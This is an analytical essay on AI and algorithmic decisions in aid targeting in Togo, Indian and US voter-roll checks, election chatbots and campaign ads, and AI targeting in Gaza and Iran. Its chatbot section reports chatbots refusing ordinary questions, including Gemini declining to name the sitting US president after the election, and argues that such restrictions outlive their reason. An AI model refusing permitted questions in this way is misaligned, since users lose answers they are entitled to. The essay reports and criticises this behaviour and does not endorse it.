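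The team used satellite images to identify the cantons. Existing software, trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries, had estimated the wealth of every square of land 2.4 kilometres across, and the team averaged these estimates over each canton's population.

The team used phone records to find the poorest people within those cantons. In September 2020, interviewers called thousands of phone users in the eligible areas and asked about their households and possessions. The team matched 8,915 usable interviews to records from Togo's two phone companies, which show when, where and for how long people call and how they use mobile money, but not what they say. It then trained a machine-learning model to predict wealth from hundreds of features of these records, of which the most important was where people made their calls. The team used the model to estimate the wealth of every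 subscriber, and people with low estimates could receive payments from November.

### Better than a map, worse than a survey

The available money covered 29% of the people who registered, so Aiken and colleagues asked how many of the poorest 29% each method would have selected for the rural programme and for a hypothetical national one.

| Method of selection | Poorest reached, rural programme | Poorest reached, national simulation |
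|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 29% |
| Informal workers, as in April 2020 | 22% | 24% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Poorest occupations first | 41% | 52% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Ideal household survey | not measured | 63% |

In the villages, the phone method beat every alternative in the table that the government could have used. Compared with picking whole districts, it reduced the share of poor people wrongly left out by 13% to 21%. (*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, gives 4% to 21% for the rural programme, but the 4% comes from the national simulation.) GiveDirectly estimates that 4,000 to 8,000 more people received aid as a result. This presumably refers to people among the poorest, since the budget limited the total number of recipients.

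Across the whole country, the advantage almost disappears. Paying farm workers first would have done slightly better. An up-to-date survey of every household would have done much better, but Togo had no such survey and could not carry one out in a pandemic. The 63% figure is also inflated, because the researchers tested the survey method on the data they had used to design it, and such methods become less accurate over time.

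The rural figures also have a weakness, because interviewers could not measure consumption in a 40-minute phone call. The researchers instead defined the "true" poor with a formula based on possessions and family circumstances. That formula explains about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version designed for rural areas explains only 17%. The rural results therefore show that the phone model's estimates closely matched another estimate of poverty. The model had a smaller advantage in the national simulation, which used measured consumption, and this is a reason for caution. Aiken and colleagues had also helped to build the system they evaluated.

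A test in Afghanistan gives the approach some support. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) compared phone-based selection with the actual beneficiaries of an anti-poverty programme. Phone-based selection had an AUROC of 0.68, a little below the 0.73 for a method based on possessions. Combining phone and survey data raised the AUROC to 0.78.

### Who was still left out, and who could complain

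Even in the rural programme, the model missed 53% of the poorest phone users, and many people were never assessed by it. In the 2018–2019 household survey, 71% of rural men but only 33% of rural women owned a phone. Applicants also needed a voter card. About 40% of the eligible population tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. Registering took four attempts on average.

Aiken and colleagues found that the model was not more likely to exclude women or particular ethnic groups by mistake. But they checked this only on heads of households with phones, so the result does not cover women who had no phone. Webster, Boko and Akogbeto, in *G2Px in Togo*, note that several people could apply through one phone, but people without access to any phone could not apply. They recommend letting people register in person.

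The programme affected the privacy of far more people than it paid. Survey respondents agreed to let the researchers match their answers to their phone records, and the registration menu asked applicants for consent to use their data. However, the model estimated the wealth of every subscriber on the two networks, including millions who never applied. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) explains that the records of a mobile money payment include both people's phone numbers and balances, as well as the amount. The researchers replaced the phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure servers, but acknowledged that others can often re-identify some of the people in such data.

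Novissi had a free phone line that helped with registration and payment problems, but it was not a way to appeal a poverty score. To challenge her score, a rejected villager would have needed to know that her pattern of calls had counted against her, and then to show that she was poorer than the model estimated. GiveDirectly admits that the system is hard to explain to recipients. It consulted some of them and found that examples of imaginary people explained the system better than a list of facts.

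### Why the outcomes differed

The available alternatives, rather than accuracy, explain why Togo's aid model survived and Ofqual's grading formula did not. In tests, Ofqual's formula usually came within a grade of the right answer, while Togo's model missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. But in Togo, the researchers compared the model with the realistic alternatives and found them worse. In England, every pupil already had a grade from a teacher who knew them, and the formula lowered four in ten of those grades.

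The Togo team also tested its model on people like those it would serve, with current data, just before the payments began. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a model and phone records about 18 months old, precision fell by 10% to 14%, which cancelled most of the gain over choosing whole districts. The survey behind the model took two weeks, so an emergency need not rule out such a test. Given what the government knew and the harm that waiting would have done to hungry people, using the model was reasonable. Ofqual deployed its formula prematurely for individual grades, although it had decent evidence that the formula would keep national results stable.

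The absence of protest in Togo is weak evidence of success. Villagers who were refused aid had nothing to compare their scores with, whereas English pupils could compare two grades. Hundreds of thousands of those pupils also had a grievance on the same morning, and they had parents who vote and teachers who could explain what had happened. The errors in Togo are public because researchers looked for them.

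The English reversal was a fast safeguard compared with Edward Bridges's case over the police cameras in Cardiff, which took him more than two years to win. The exam boards could change course in days because they already had the teachers' grades in their computers, and because a grade, unlike a missed meal, can be corrected afterwards. If Togo had withdrawn its model, the government would have had to fall back on choosing whole districts, and fewer of the poorest people would have been paid, according to its own researchers' figures.

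## AI in elections: voter rolls, voter information and campaign advertising

Mistakes in an election are harder to correct than mistakes in exam grades. English pupils got their teachers' grades back four days after the A-level results, but a voter who returns to the roll after polling day has still missed the vote. In the Indian state of West Bengal, judges removed about 2.7 million people from the electoral roll before the state election of April 2026. Most of these cases began when a computer flagged the voter. Appeal tribunals cleared 1,607 people in time to vote.

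### How the Indian software flagged voters

The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs elections, started a Special Intensive Revision (SIR) of the voter rolls in Bihar in June 2025 and extended it to 12 more states and territories that autumn. All voters had to register again. In the second phase, people did not need documents if they could trace themselves or a relative to the roll from the last such revision, held between 2002 and 2004. The Commission called this "mapping". Booth-level officers, the local staff who go door to door, entered the links in an app, and software checked them against the old roll.

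The Commission has published no manual for this software. The fullest account comes from The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists who watched it run on officers' phones, attended part of a training meeting and interviewed more than 20 local officials. The software flagged a "logical discrepancy" if the relative's name differed from the one on the old roll, or if the voter's gender did not fit the name. It did the same if a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter, if a grandparent was less than 40 years older, or if more than six voters had linked themselves to the same ancestor. The Reporters' Collective found that the Commission kept changing the software during the revision, which may be why other accounts give slightly different limits.

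These are fixed rules, not machine learning. AI was probably used one step earlier. Most of West Bengal's 2002 rolls were on paper and in Bengali, so the Commission had computers read them and convert the names into English letters. eNewsroom's *From Banerjee to ‘Byneerjnzee’* reports that AI tools did the conversion. Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister and an opponent of the revision, also complained about the use of AI in a letter to the Commission, according to The Tribune. The Commission has not disclosed which tools it used.

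The conversion turned one family's surname, Banerjee, into "Byneerjnzee". Members of the Oraon tribal community usually spell a common surname "Xalxo" in English, but the software produced "Khalkho" from the Bengali and flagged the difference. It also flagged people who had shortened Mohammed to Md or Chattopadhyay to Chatterjee. Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court, himself a Bengali, objected in February that people were getting notices for leaving out the common middle name Kumar. He called the software's tools "very restrictive", according to LiveLaw's *West Bengal SIR*.

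A senior election official told the journalists, "We don't know if the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60% accurate". Checking 400 randomly chosen entries against the paper rolls would have measured the accuracy to within about five percentage points. The Commission did not answer when The Reporters' Collective asked whether it had done any such test.

The Commission had recent reason to be careful. On 24 November 2025, it told the Supreme Court that an older program for finding duplicate voters, which compares personal details and photographs, had given unreliable results. Eight days later it switched the program back on without the field checks its own manual required. The lists from the discrepancy software also came late. Officers in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, began receiving them between 18 and 20 December, and the draft roll was due on the 26th. One officer had already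 finished the work and had to start again.

### Thousands of notices a day

In mid-December the software flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal (17% of the electorate) and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh (41%). The West Bengal figure had fallen to 9.5 million by 2 January, without any public explanation. But on 19 January the Supreme Court of India put the number at about 13.6 million in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026).

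A local official was supposed to consider each case before summoning the voter to a hearing. The Commission told the court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that officials signed them after considering them. The Reporters' Collective found two officials who, with a few deputies, were signing 4,000 to 5,000 a day, or one every six to seven seconds over an eight-hour day. Booth-level officers often knew the families and could have cleared up a spelling difference on the spot, but one said he would "not risk it" and had served a notice even where a single syllable differed.

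Human review protected people much less here than at the Paris Olympics, where an operator could discard a false alert before it affected anyone. In West Bengal, the easiest course for officials was to pass a flag on, and the voter then had to disprove it. By 24 January, three weeks before the final roll was due, the Commission had prepared more than 15 million summonses and delivered 9.5 million, and 3 million people had attended.

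The Commission did have a real problem. It told the court that more than 200 voters had named each of two people as their parent. In The Siasat Daily's *West Bengal SIR*, officials explain such cases as fake voters attaching themselves to genuine families. A rule that catches 200 supposed children is sensible, but the Commission set the limit far lower. A man with three children can easily have more than six voting descendants if grandchildren count. Most flags were for other reasons. NewKerala's *West Bengal Voter List* gives the Commission's breakdown of 9.1 million cases, of which 5.1 million were name mismatches and 2.4 million involved six or more voters linked to one father.

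The Reporters' Collective found that the flags were especially common in Muslim-majority districts such as Malda and Murshidabad. The spelling rule could have caused this unintentionally, since names such as Mohammed and Sheikh have common abbreviations. Nobody has published flag rates by religion that would show how large the difference was.

### The Supreme Court steps in

On 19 January, the judges ordered officials to display the names of flagged voters in public places, give these voters ten more days and hear them in person or through a representative. The judges did not stop the use of the software.

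A month later the process was stuck. The state government and the Commission distrusted each other and were arguing over whether the state had supplied officials senior enough to decide the cases. On 20 February, the Supreme Court of India used its constitutional power to do "complete justice" and gave the pending cases to serving and retired judges. It expected them to finish in a week or ten days. Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR* records that within days the court learned that about 8 million cases would take the available judges some 80 days. It then brought in more judges from two neighbouring states. The judges decided more than 6 million objections by the first week of April.

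On 10 March, the court also created appeal tribunals made up of former senior judges. All 19 were to start work on 13 April, ten days before voting began, with 3.4 million appeals already waiting. That day, the Supreme Court of India ruled that people could vote if a tribunal allowed their appeal at least two days before polling, but that a pending appeal gave no right to vote. The judges reasoned that if excluded people could vote while their appeals were pending, objectors could demand that people still on the roll be barred while objections against them were pending.

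Wrongly excluding a citizen is the more serious mistake, however, because it takes away the only vote they have, while an ineligible voter adds just one vote to the count. American law offers a way around the court's difficulty by letting someone whose registration is in dispute cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count only if the person turns out to be eligible.

### How many voters were wrongly flagged or removed

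| Stage in West Bengal | People |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the software, mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million |
| Cases decided by judges, by early April 2026 | more than 6 million |
| Found ineligible and removed by judges | 2,716,393 |
| Appeals by excluded voters | about 700,000 |
| Cleared by a tribunal in time to vote | 1,607 |

The number of removals comes from The Wire, and the last figure from Devdiscourse's *Bengal SIR*. The judges also handled voters whom officers could not link to the old roll at all, so the rows do not describe exactly the same group.

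Most flags pointed to people who were entitled to vote. International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* (2026) reports up to 9.1 million removals in total, including dead, absent and duplicate voters. About 5.8 million of these came before the hearings, which leaves at most 3.3 million later removals. Even if all of those began with a flag, about three-quarters of the 13.1 million flagged voters stayed on the roll. Many flags marked a real but unimportant difference between two records, like the correct but irrelevant alerts in the Paris metro.

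It is much harder to say how many of the 2.7 million removals were wrong. Official figures in Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR* show that by 7 August the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals, about 2% of the total, and that 91% of those decisions put the voter on the roll. The article wrongly attributes all 3.8 million appeals to excluded voters. Jain (2026), in *West Bengal SIR*, reports that the Supreme Court later heard that about 3.1 million of them challenged somebody else's inclusion.

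The 91% may not hold for everyone who was removed, because people with good documents are more likely to appeal and tribunals may have taken the clearest cases first. The share was 61.5% when the tribunals had decided only 6,581 appeals. If 61.5% to 91% of the 700,000 excluded voters who appealed were right, the judges wrongly removed 430,000 to 640,000 of them. Nobody has tested the cases of the 2 million who did not appeal.

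The deployment was premature. The Commission used data whose accuracy had not been measured to challenge the votes of millions, even though it had evidence from its own duplicate-finder that such matching could fail. The election date was fixed, but the Commission chose to hold its first intensive revision in two decades in the months before it.

The category has remained in use since the election. The News Minute reports that Karnataka could apply up to 11 types of discrepancy and that the triggers vary from state to state. Delhi also used the category, although it does not have to elect a new assembly until 2030. *SC flags mechanical SIR notices in Delhi* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court expressed concern in September about machine-generated notices there. *India’s SIR Voter Purge Shows Digital Authoritarianism in Action* (Gupta, 2026) puts removals across the country at 130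 million. That total does not measure the software's errors, because it includes people who had died or moved.

### The American citizenship check is database matching

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, many US states checked their voter rolls with SAVE, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system. A state submits a voter's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and SAVE, which is not AI, looks for those details in federal immigration and Social Security records. The Immigration and Naturalization Service set it up in the late 1980s to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits, and the Department of Homeland Security later took it over. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security data and let states upload voter records in bulk.

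SAVE flags far fewer people than the Indian software. In October 2025, Texas announced that it had flagged 2,724 possible non-citizens among more than 18 million registered voters. SAVE's typical error is also different, and it mainly affects naturalised Americans, because Social Security records often still list people as foreigners after they become citizens. In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials found that about a quarter of the flagged voters had already shown proof of citizenship to the state's driving licence agency. ProPublica and the Texas Tribune reported in February 2026 that the department had to correct answers it had given to at least five states.

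A state can catch these errors by checking its own files before writing to voters. Texas instead passed the names to the counties, which gave voters 30 days to prove their citizenship. Like the Indian check, the Texas one gave an old record more weight than a current registration until the voter produced documents, although only one of the two systems used AI at any stage.

### Chatbots and voters' questions

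When voters began asking chatbots about elections, companies took the opposite approach. They responded to an approaching vote by restricting a product that was already in use.

In early tests, chatbots often gave wrong answers to questions about elections. In 2023, the research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about elections in Switzerland and two German states, and found factual errors in about a third of its answers. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, ran another test in January 2024. They put 26 questions that a voter might ask to five leading models, and election officials and other experts rated the 130 answers. The raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. GPT-4 was wrong in about a fifth of its answers and Google's Gemini in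 about two-thirds. None of the five models correctly explained that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at a polling place.

Meta objected that the testers had used a version of its model meant for developers, not the product the public saw. This is a fair criticism of the error rates, since a consumer product may add a search engine or a warning. All these models are long out of date, so the rates are a poor guide to the accuracy of a chatbot in late 2026.

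After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly told users that the deadline to change the ballot had passed in nine states. The answer circulated for about ten days, and five state election chiefs wrote to X's owner, Elon Musk, to complain. X then changed Grok to direct people with election questions to Vote.gov, an official website.

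Other companies had already adopted such a rule. Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict its chatbot's answers on elections "out of an abundance of caution". OpenAI directed Americans who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, and counted about a million such responses in the month before the 2024 vote. Redirecting questions about where and when to vote is only a small inconvenience to users, who can find the right answer in one click and may lose their chance to vote if a chatbot gets it wrong.

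The argument for refusing to answer is weaker when the question is about policies or public figures. In March 2025, four months after the election, TechCrunch found that Gemini still sometimes declined to name the sitting US president. Restrictions adopted for an event can outlast it, as permissions can, and a company has little reason to review a rule that doesn't embarrass it.

Chatbots also did not always refuse to answer. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. It gave them profiles matching the positions of different parties and asked which party to choose. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. They almost never recommended some centrist parties, even for profiles that matched those parties' positions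 on everything. This kind of error is harder for a voter to notice than a wrong date, because there is no official answer to compare it with.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026), which cites Poynter, gives the best-known count for the midterms. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that the 2024 figure was little more than $60,000. Such a small base makes the increase look more dramatic than the total. Spending on AI-generated ads was less than 2% of the $10.8 billion in political advertising that the research firm AdImpact had forecast for the whole election cycle before the campaign.

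Many AI-generated campaign ads contained nothing that would deceive a voter. Campaigns used AI instead of buying stock footage for generic scenes, such as a family at a kitchen table. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that the deceptive half would have been cheap to produce without AI. Selective editing and actors reading an opponent's words are old campaign methods, and most viewers already distrust attack ads.

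This argument applies to most of the ads, but not to those that fabricate footage of a real person speaking. In October 2025, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking a sentence about the government shutdown. He had said the sentence to a news outlet, but the footage was artificial. In 2026, an ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. Viewers can more easily discount a narrator's summary of what a candidate believes than a film of the candidate saying it.

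The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and more than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Failing to disclose AI use does not necessarily break a rule, because no federal law requires a general AI label on campaign ads. More than half the states have laws on political deepfakes, but these typically cover deceptive images of real people shortly before a vote. Google and Meta require advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content but exempt minor edits.

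Courts have also weakened the state rules. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws, one that required large platforms to block deceptive election content and another that banned distributing it near an election. The judge ruled that the first conflicted with federal protection for websites and the second with freedom of speech. When authorities have punished someone for a fake, they have acted slowly. In January 2024, a political consultant used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million eight months later, and a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

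### Correcting errors before the vote

US federal law requires states to finish any systematic removal of ineligible voters from the rolls at least 90 days before a federal election, which in 2026 meant by 5 August. A voter whom software wrongly flags in July therefore has three months to correct the error. In October 2024, however, the US Supreme Court let Virginia continue a programme that had removed about 1,600 suspected non-citizens within the 90 days, although lower courts had ordered the state to restore them.

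US federal courts also follow the *Purcell* principle, named after a 2006 Supreme Court case, that judges should not normally change election rules shortly before a vote. The principle is sensible because late changes confuse voters and officials, but it gives an advantage to whoever acts last. If an authority introduces untested software in the final weeks before an election, judges may consider it too late to intervene, even though the authority may have had to defend the same software in court a year earlier.

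India's judges did intervene, and spent a great deal of time doing so, but they put off deciding whether the discrepancy category was legal. Roy reports in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR* that on 28 October 2026, six months after West Bengal voted, Justice Bagchi said the court had allowed the category there only as an interim measure and had never ruled on its legality. Three days later, in *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?*, Krishnan asked what would follow if the court now struck it down. A ruling could restore people to the roll for the next election, but they would still have missed the vote in April.

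## AI target selection in the wars in Gaza and Iran

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240, starting a war whose timing Israel did not choose. Within weeks, Israeli officers were bombing targets that software had helped to pick. The United States chose when to attack Iran, and did so on 28 February 2026 with the help of a targeting system that included a commercial language model, which most of its units had begun to use within the past year. Unlike voters in West Bengal, people whom the software picked by mistake in either war could not appeal, so nearly all the protection had to come before the strike.

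### From a ranked list to a strike

The software in both wars is a form of *decision support*. It combines data such as satellite images and intercepted communications, ranks people or places by how likely they are to be military targets, and proposes targets to an officer. The officer is supposed to examine the evidence, and a commander then decides whether to attack. An *autonomous weapon*, by contrast, picks a target and fires without a further human decision. US policy requires senior officials to review most such weapons in advance, though the Pentagon can waive the review for an urgent military need.

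Decision support seems safer because a person can reject each proposal, though how much safer depends on the time and information that person has.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

Israel's military used two AI systems that became widely known. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender proposes people. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. The investigation relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools.

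According to these officers, Lavender learned from data on known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army set a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, but nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

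In earlier wars, the army had attacked only senior commanders in their homes. There were a few dozen of them, and officers investigated each one at length. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of the armed wings as a target. This decision made the list far too long for that kind of investigation and so created the demand for automation.

Officers had previously used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and approved dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their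 ranks.

If the 90% held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. In a population of 2.3 million, an error rate of roughly one person in 600 would be enough to produce that many mistakes. The software's precision would still be far higher than that of the police cameras in Cardiff, but errors there had much less serious consequences, since a false match led at worst to an awkward conversation with an officer.

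The sample was large enough to measure precision to within a few percentage points, but it tested the system only as it stood that day. B. said that superiors kept shouting for more targets, and that on days when the list ran short, officers attacked people with lower scores. At times the system then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. The check had not measured how often Lavender was wrong at those lower thresholds.

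The check on the target's sex was also badly suited to the mistakes officers expected, because any male would have passed it. B. said most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

B. nevertheless defended the system. He trusted statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and everyone in his unit had lost somebody. His argument is serious because grieving and exhausted people also make mistakes. To test it, the army would have had to compare Lavender's errors with those of officers working by hand, as researchers in Togo compared their aid model with the government's other options, but no such comparison is public.

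The army's high limit on civilian deaths probably put more civilians at risk than the software's errors did. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant. People set that limit, and even perfectly accurate software would not have changed it. If strikes killed even a tenth of the permitted number on average, a hundred strikes would kill at least 150 civilians, whereas ten of the hundred targets would be people Lavender had marked by mistake.

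### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) rejects this description. In its explanation of the two tools, last updated in October 2026, the IDF says it is "completely false" that they select targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully. It describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests which physical objects an analyst should look at, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that being in the database does not make someone a target.

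Under the IDF's stated procedure, a trained analyst examines a suggestion and its sources, then determines whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a military target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding. An operational commander who did not identify the target then decides whether to strike. Before each attack, the military must weigh the expected advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and it may not make that assessment for a whole category of targets at once. Neither tool may be the only basis for identifying a target.

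In a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military also denied having any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said Hamas places fighters and equipment in houses, schools and hospitals. The six officers partly agreed with that last point, but said the army often chose to strike militants at home when no fighting was going on there.

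There is a good case for such tools if officers use them as the IDF describes. Hamas has tens of thousands of members who live among civilians, and there are more records about them than anyone could read. Software that finds a contradiction between two records could save an innocent person's life.

### What outsiders can confirm

The IDF and the officers agree that the tools exist and that analysts used them in the war. Their accounts of the review could also both be partly right, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. But if the army officially approved a 20-second check, as the officers say, it did not require the independent examination it says it required.

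The public evidence favours the officers' account that the software made predictions about people. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military data science and AI centre. He described a system, first used in May 2021, that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranked the results and applied a threshold. He did not call it Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. According to a report preserved in the AI Incident Database, the military acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

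The claims about the 37,000 people, the sample check and the 20 seconds depend on testimony from unnamed officers. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, explains in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wants at least three sources for a claim based only on testimony. He adds that The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilians. He also says he sets out to expose war crimes, and that aim may have influenced which parts of long interviews he used.

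The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved Lavender's lists. Another said the army added tens of thousands of names a few weeks into the war. Abraham later said that checking the target's sex was the only supervision for "many, many months". It is therefore impossible to say how many strikes began with a Lavender score, or how many people those strikes killed. The military could settle much of this by releasing the results of the sample check and the times at which officers opened and approved each proposal.

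If the officers are right, the deployment was premature, because a single sample cannot justify killing people without reviewing the evidence again, especially after the threshold has changed. If the IDF is right, Lavender needed much less testing, because an analyst repeated the work each time.

### How many minutes per target?

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said his forces used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that their new system produced 100 in a day. The pace of strikes in the war was well above that. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports more than 22,000 targets struck by mid-December, or about 360 a day excluding the week-long truce. In Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the American think tank CSIS.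 Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days.

The table divides the 1,440 minutes in a day by the number of targets, first for one team reviewing targets around the clock and then for 20 such teams. The number 20 is invented, because neither military has said how many reviewers it had.

| Campaign | Targets struck per day | Time per target, one team | Time per target, 20 teams |
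|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, October to mid-December 2023 | about 360 | 4 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Iran, first 24 hours | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Iran, first 38 days | about 340 | 4 minutes | 84 minutes |

A high number of strikes therefore does not prove that the review was careless. With enough trained people, an army could spend an hour on each target. The real review times would be shorter than those in the table if reviewers also had to consider proposals they rejected. Kochavi said Israel attacked only half of the targets its system produced, which would cut the time per target in half. Planners can also review targets before a war, and the United States had that opportunity because it chose when to attack. But prepared lists run out, and B. said his unit got through its targets "very quickly".

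Israel saved a lot of time by reviewing Lavender's list so quickly. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could approve all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour per person, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 working days for 50 officers. That is a long time in a war, but the longer review was possible, and the army could have started with the most dangerous people.

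Another officer said there was no time in war to investigate every target, and that junior militants were not worth the effort. The point about time has some force, because a militant whom the army leaves alone may kill soldiers the next day. But if a junior militant matters too little to justify half an hour of an analyst's time, it is hard to see why the strike could not wait.

Very short reviews also make it hard to tell whether anyone is reviewing at all, as with the mass signing of voter summonses in West Bengal. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

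### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The data company Palantir built the American system, Maven Smart System. Senior US officials have said that the Pentagon relied on it in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That figure measures speed, and no error rate for the system's proposals in Iran is publicly known.

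The language model inside it was new. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, is a general-purpose model of the kind that also runs public chatbots. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, as George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) notes. Adoption was very fast by the standards of military procurement. By the following March, most American military units were using Claude with Maven every day, according to two Washington Post sources cited in Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*.

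According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the Washington Post and The Guardian, the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their locations and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. This legal function deserves more attention than it has received, because legal assessment is part of the review. If software proposes a building based on an outdated record and then assesses the strike's legality from the same record, the legal assessment will not reveal the mistake.

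Officials have publicly confirmed Maven's role, but the details about Claude come mainly from unnamed sources. As of early March, the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the model.

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. No public finding shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, or that either system failed to flag it as a school. The timing alone does not show that AI was at fault, since people chose wrong targets long before they had AI.

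Investigators could determine whether AI contributed to the deaths if the system recorded who or what first proposed the building as a target, how old the information was, and how long each reviewer spent on it. Without those records, neither critics nor the Pentagon can show whether it did.

### Anthropic's contract terms as a safeguard

The Pentagon's deadline in a dispute with Anthropic fell the day before the war began. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contract still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive,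 Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March, during the war, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government. But the US military kept using Claude in Iran. Sources cited by Responsible Statecraft said Claude was so central to Maven that the Pentagon would not phase it out before finding a replacement.

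The Pentagon argues that the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier's restrictions could endanger a mission. The appeals court that later ruled in its favour took this risk seriously. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government whose military policy they dislike, but not a company that writes restrictions into a contract.

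Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It opposed domestic mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights and said the government was punishing it for its views. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. Anthropic had also stated its restrictions openly, so military planners could avoid relying on Claude for the prohibited tasks. The Pentagon could reply that it may not know in advance which tasks it will need in a war.

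Two courts have reached different conclusions, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations on 27 August as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Her order also blocked the government-wide ban, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

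On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to consider Claude unreliable for military operations and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

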